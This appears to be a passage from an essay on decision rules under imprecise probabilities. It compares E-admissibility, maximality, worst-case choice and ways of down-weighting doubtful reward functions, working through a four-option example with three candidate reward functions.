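R3 is the only reward function that favours Bold, so a defender of E-admissibility can blame the set instead of the rule. On this view, the agent should have left R3 out or given it less weight than R1 and R2.

E-admissibility cannot give a member of the set less influence, even one that the agent finds barely worth including. Jesse Clifton, a judge in an essay competition on acting under deep uncertainty, called being uniquely best under some member "a very thin form of support", since the same option may look terrible under the others (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*).

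### What the middle of an interval adds

JohannWolfgang makes a related complaint about maximality in a short essay published on 17 August 2026, which EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists as *A Note Against the Maximality Rule*. In the essay's example, an agent thinks the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe lies between 0.45 and 0.65. The agent can support a pause, oppose it or do neither, and maximality permits all three. The essay argues that the agent might as well have kept only the two ends of the interval. The interval leans towards the pause being helpful, but the choice doesn't reflect this. The essay likens searching the interval for a probability that favours each option to motivated reasoning.

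To test this, suppose supporting the pause is worth 1 if the pause helps and −1 if it does harm, opposing it is worth −1 if the pause helps and 1 if it does harm, and doing neither is worth 0.02 because it saves effort. If p is the probability that the pause helps, the expected values of supporting, opposing and doing neither are 2p − 1, 1 − 2p and 0.02.

The essay is right about maximality, which gives the same answer with or without the weighted averages of the two ends. But E-admissibility can depend on them. Doing neither is best only when p is between 0.49 and 0.51, so E-admissibility permits it if the set is the whole interval from 0.45 to 0.65 and forbids it if the set contains only the two ends.

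The lean also affects how the agent responds to evidence. Supporting the pause would become the only permitted option if every probability in the interval rose by more than 0.06, while opposing it would become the only permitted option if every probability fell by more than 0.16. The agent therefore still has the information about the lean, although this helps little if it has to choose now.

An earlier discussion, *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, contains a similar objection. If a forecaster gives a range of 10–40% and says nothing more, the objector would weigh the two ends equally and use 25%. The reply is that this criticises imprecise probabilities themselves, not maximality. *Should you go with your best guess?* also rejects averaging, arguing that a set preserves the information that the agent lacks sufficient reason to commit to one guess. That is a good answer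 if the agent has no view about which members of the set are more plausible, but if it does have one, the set omits that view and neither rule can recover it.

JohannWolfgang also mentions a stricter rule that a defender could adopt as a principle of caution. The agent chooses an option only if its lowest plausible value is higher than the highest plausible value of every alternative. This excludes Bold, but it also excludes every other option in the table, since even Steady's lowest value, 7, is below P's highest, 12. The agent would therefore need a default. It would also refuse to choose an option worth 13, 5 and 9 over P, because 5 is less than 12, even though P is one point worse under every candidate reward function. The rule also needs a common scale, because it compares values across reward functions.

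### Measuring the support for an option

An agent could keep R3 and ask how much of its set supports Bold. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes two measures. Both concern the probability distributions in the set under which an option x has the highest expected utility.

The maximal extent is the greatest distance between two distributions in that region, where distance is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one state. If the set represents a committee of experts, this measures how far two experts can disagree while both ranking x first. A long, thin region can have a large maximal extent even though x stops being best after a small move across its width.

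Consider moves that raise or lower the probability of one state by ε and spread the opposite change evenly over the other states. The uniform extent is the largest ε for which some distribution in the region can make any of these moves without leaving the region.

Jansen and colleagues compute both measures by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. It works here because "x is best" means that the expected value of x is at least that of each rival. For the maximal extent, they solve one program per state to find two distributions that both make x best and differ as much as possible on that state, then take the largest difference across states. For the uniform extent, they solve a single program to find the starting point and the largest ε together.

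In their small example, one option gives a reward of 1 in the first of two states, another gives 1 in the second, and the probability of the first state lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The first option is best when that probability is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the second when it is between 0.3 and 0.5. The options have maximal extents of 0.3 and 0.2 and uniform extents of 0.15 and 0.1, so the first option ranks higher on both measures. In a larger example with ten stocks and five economic scenarios, the two E-admissible stocks have maximal extents of about 0.15 and 0.2 but the same uniform extent, 0.025.

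For the table of four options, there is a simpler measure. The weightings form a triangle with R1, R2 and R3 at its corners, and we can ask what share of its area supports each option. Bold is best in a small region at R3's corner. A line from that corner to the middle of the opposite side cuts the triangle in half. In each half, Bold's region is a smaller triangle that extends 42/150 of the way along this line and 42/154 of the way along the outer edge. Its share of the area is therefore

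(42/150) × (42/154) ≈ 0.076.

P and Q divide the rest equally.

| Option | Share of weightings | Maximal extent | Uniform extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7.6% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| P | 46.2% | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Q | 46.2% | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Steady | none | none | none |

An agent that used any of these measures as a secondary criterion would avoid Bold here. But a large share doesn't make an option safe. If Bold were worth 5,000 under R3, it would be best on about 96% of the triangle and still be worth −100 under R1 and R2. Steady has no share, yet it is never worth less than 7. The shares also depend on how each reward function is scaled. For example, multiplying R3 by 10 raises Bold's share from 7.6% to about 63%.

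Measuring by area also treats equal areas of the triangle as equally important. An agent willing to do that could average over the whole triangle, which gives each reward function a weight of one third. Levi would say that this agent is no longer suspending judgement.

Jansen and colleagues also measure how close an excluded option is to being E-admissible. Their criterion lets an option beat each rival under a different distribution, as maximality does, but those distributions must lie within a chosen distance of one another. At a distance of zero this is E-admissibility, and at a large enough distance it is maximality. In the example about stocks, the stock with the best worst case isn't E-admissible, but it passes at a distance of only 0.01, and they suggest that this could make it preferable to the two E-admissible stocks. Steady is further from being E-admissible. It beats P only where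 R2's weight exceeds R1's by at least 0.25, and beats Q only where R1's weight exceeds R2's by at least 0.25. If we add up the differences in the weights to measure distance, as they do, Steady passes only at 0.5 or more, on a scale that runs to 2.

### Preferring by degrees

Vinding (2026) objects in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* to the power that maximality gives a single dissenting member. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, an act has an expected value between a tiny loss and a gain of 1,000,000. Maximality permits doing nothing. If a little new evidence then turns the tiny loss into a tiny gain, maximality requires the act. Vinding finds it implausible that so little evidence could matter so much, and would let preferences come in degrees.

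As an illustration, Vinding compares the midpoints of the options' ranges. If neither x nor y is better under every member, the degree to which the agent should favour x over y is

(midpoint of x − midpoint of y) / (half-width of x + half-width of y).

P ranges from 4 to 12 and Bold from −100 to 50, so their midpoints are 8 and −25. The agent should favour P over Bold to a degree of 33/79, or about 0.42. But a midpoint is the average of the lowest and highest values, as in Hurwicz's rule with α at one half, so it also ignores the values in between. If Bold were worth 5,000 under R3, its midpoint would be 2,450 and the agent should favour Bold.

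Vinding doesn't insist on midpoints, and suggests adding information about which members of the set are better supported. A commenter on Vinding's essay replies that there may be no such information. If each member is one admissible way of representing the evidence, none is an outlier. Whether this is right probably depends on where the set comes from. If R1, R2 and R3 are hypotheses about what one person wants, that person's behaviour can support some of them more than others. If they are values the agent is torn between, it's harder to see what would make one less reliable than the others.

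### Discarding the unreliable ones

Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule also uses each probability function's degree of reliability, which depends on how well the agent's information supports the function. The agent sets a minimum reliability, discards every function below it and applies the worst-case rule to the rest. An agent willing to take more risks sets a higher minimum and so considers fewer functions.

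Suppose R1 and R2 each have a reliability of 0.9 and R3 has a reliability of 0.3. A minimum of 0.5 removes R3, and with a bare list of candidates, E-admissibility then permits only P and Q. A more careful agent might lower the minimum to 0.2, which keeps R3. E-admissibility would then permit Bold again, but the change would be harmless under the worst-case rule, because the agent takes Steady either way.

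If the set includes weighted averages, the agent can cap R3's weight instead. A cap of 0.5 is well below the 0.72 that Bold needs and leaves Bold worth at most −25, so Bold is neither E-admissible nor maximal. The cap removes a quarter of the triangle, though most of the weightings it removes supported P or Q. The worst-case rule still selects Steady, because the cap doesn't affect R1 or R2.

A cap on R3 alone requires a reason to single it out. Without one, the agent could trim all three corners equally. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, give axioms under which an agent shrinks its set towards a central point and then applies the worst-case rule. For the triangle, the central point gives each reward function a weight of one third. A number ε from 0 to 1 sets how much of the original size remains, and an option's score is

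ε·(lowest value) + (1 − ε)·(value at the central point).

P and Q score 8 − 4ε, Steady scores 7, and Bold scores −50 − 50ε. We can apply E-admissibility to the same shrunken triangles for comparison.

| ε | Highest weight on R3 | Worst-case rule selects | E-admissibility permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | P or Q | P, Q |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | P or Q | P, Q |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | Steady | P, Q |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | Steady | P, Q, Bold |
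| 1 | 1 | Steady | P, Q, Bold |

Widening the set makes the worst-case rule stricter and E-admissibility more permissive. The worst-case agent switches to Steady once ε passes 0.25, and E-admissibility starts to permit Bold when ε reaches 0.58. Gajdos and colleagues prove that, under their rule, one agent is more averse to imprecise information than another exactly when its selected set contains the other's.

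The agent must discard roughly two thirds of its weightings to rule out Bold with an even-handed trim, though Bold is best on 7.6% of them. The table shows that at an ε of 0.58, the remaining triangle has about a third of the original area. Trimming a thin, doubtful margin from the edge would leave Bold permissible.

### Larger sets for higher stakes

Brian Hill, a decision theorist, proposed that an agent should use a larger set when the stakes are higher. The agent has a series of nested sets, and the larger ones reflect only the judgements in which it is more confident. This fits ordinary practice, since someone might bet a few pounds on a hunch but want firmer grounds before agreeing to surgery.

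In Hill's theory, the agent can then choose by the worst-case rule, which makes it more careful when more is at stake. For example, if it uses an ε of 0.2 for minor decisions and 0.8 for major ones, it takes P or Q when the numbers in the table are pennies and Steady when they are thousands of pounds.

With E-admissibility, the same policy permits more risk as the stakes rise. The agent can't choose Bold when it could lose 100 pennies, but it can when it could lose £100,000. To avoid this, it would have to narrow its set as the stakes rise, and so rely on its least secure judgements in its most important decisions. An agent that requires unanimity before leaving a safe default doesn't have this problem, because a larger set makes unanimity harder to reach.

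### A single weighting

When ε is 0, the set contains one weighting, so the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. It counts Bold's losses in proportion to their size and takes P or Q instead, without any special rule for caution.

A single weighting protects against Bold only to a limited extent, because large enough gains can outweigh Bold's possible losses. With a weight of only 1% on R3 and the rest split equally between R1 and R2, Bold would still be the best option if it were worth more than 10,700 under R3. A worst-case agent would reject Bold however large that number was. The single weighting also requires a common scale and exact weights for the three reward functions, and the agent considered a set because it couldn't justify exact weights.

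### Who sets the cut-off

A minimum reliability, a cap and a value of ε all have to be chosen. For Gajdos and colleagues, the agent's preferences determine ε, so its value reflects the agent's attitude to imprecision and doesn't show which members are wrong. Gärdenfors and Sahlin likewise tie the minimum reliability to the agent's willingness to take risks.

Jansen and colleagues also suggest that a politician could listen only to experts whose opinions are not too far from her own. A politician whose views are close to R1 and R2 would exclude R3, but only because it differs from her views. One whose views match R3 could exclude R1 and R2 by the same test, and would then have to choose Bold.

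Small differences in where the line is drawn can also matter, since capping R3's weight at 0.71 excludes Bold but capping it at 0.73 does not. *Should you go with your best guess?* concedes that the edges of a set are vague, and that the agent may not want to say whether 0.42 belongs in an interval written as 0.45 to 0.65. Clifton, commenting on Vinding's essay, thinks these edges are so vague in practice that even a preference by degrees may not settle what the agent should do.

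If the agent discards R3 and R3 turns out to be right, it gets 8 from P or Q instead of 50. The loss can be much worse when the discarded reward function was the only one that assigned a low value to a disastrous option. Suppose the set contains 99 copies of R3 and one copy of R1, so that R1 is the extreme member. If the agent removes R1, Bold is the only E-admissible option, and the agent gets −100 if R1 was right. If it had kept R1, E-admissibility would have permitted P as well, and the worst-case rule would have required P, whose lowest value would be 8.

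The agent could discard extreme reward functions only when they favour dangerous options, and keep those that rate such options very low. That would exclude Bold in both cases, but the agent would be choosing its hypotheses by their consequences. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that an unwelcome verdict from a decision rule doesn't justify ad hoc changes to beliefs. If the agent's real objection to R3 is that it might lose 100 by choosing Bold, it would be more honest to put that objection in the decision rule.

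Capping a weight is easier to correct than deleting a reward function. If the weights are probabilities, an agent that gives R3 no weight can never restore it by updating on evidence, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. An agent that caps R3's weight at 0.5 can still raise it above the cap when evidence favours R3. For example, if the agent observes something ten times as likely under R3 as under R1 or R2, the highest weight on R3 in its set rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, and E-admissibility permits Bold again.
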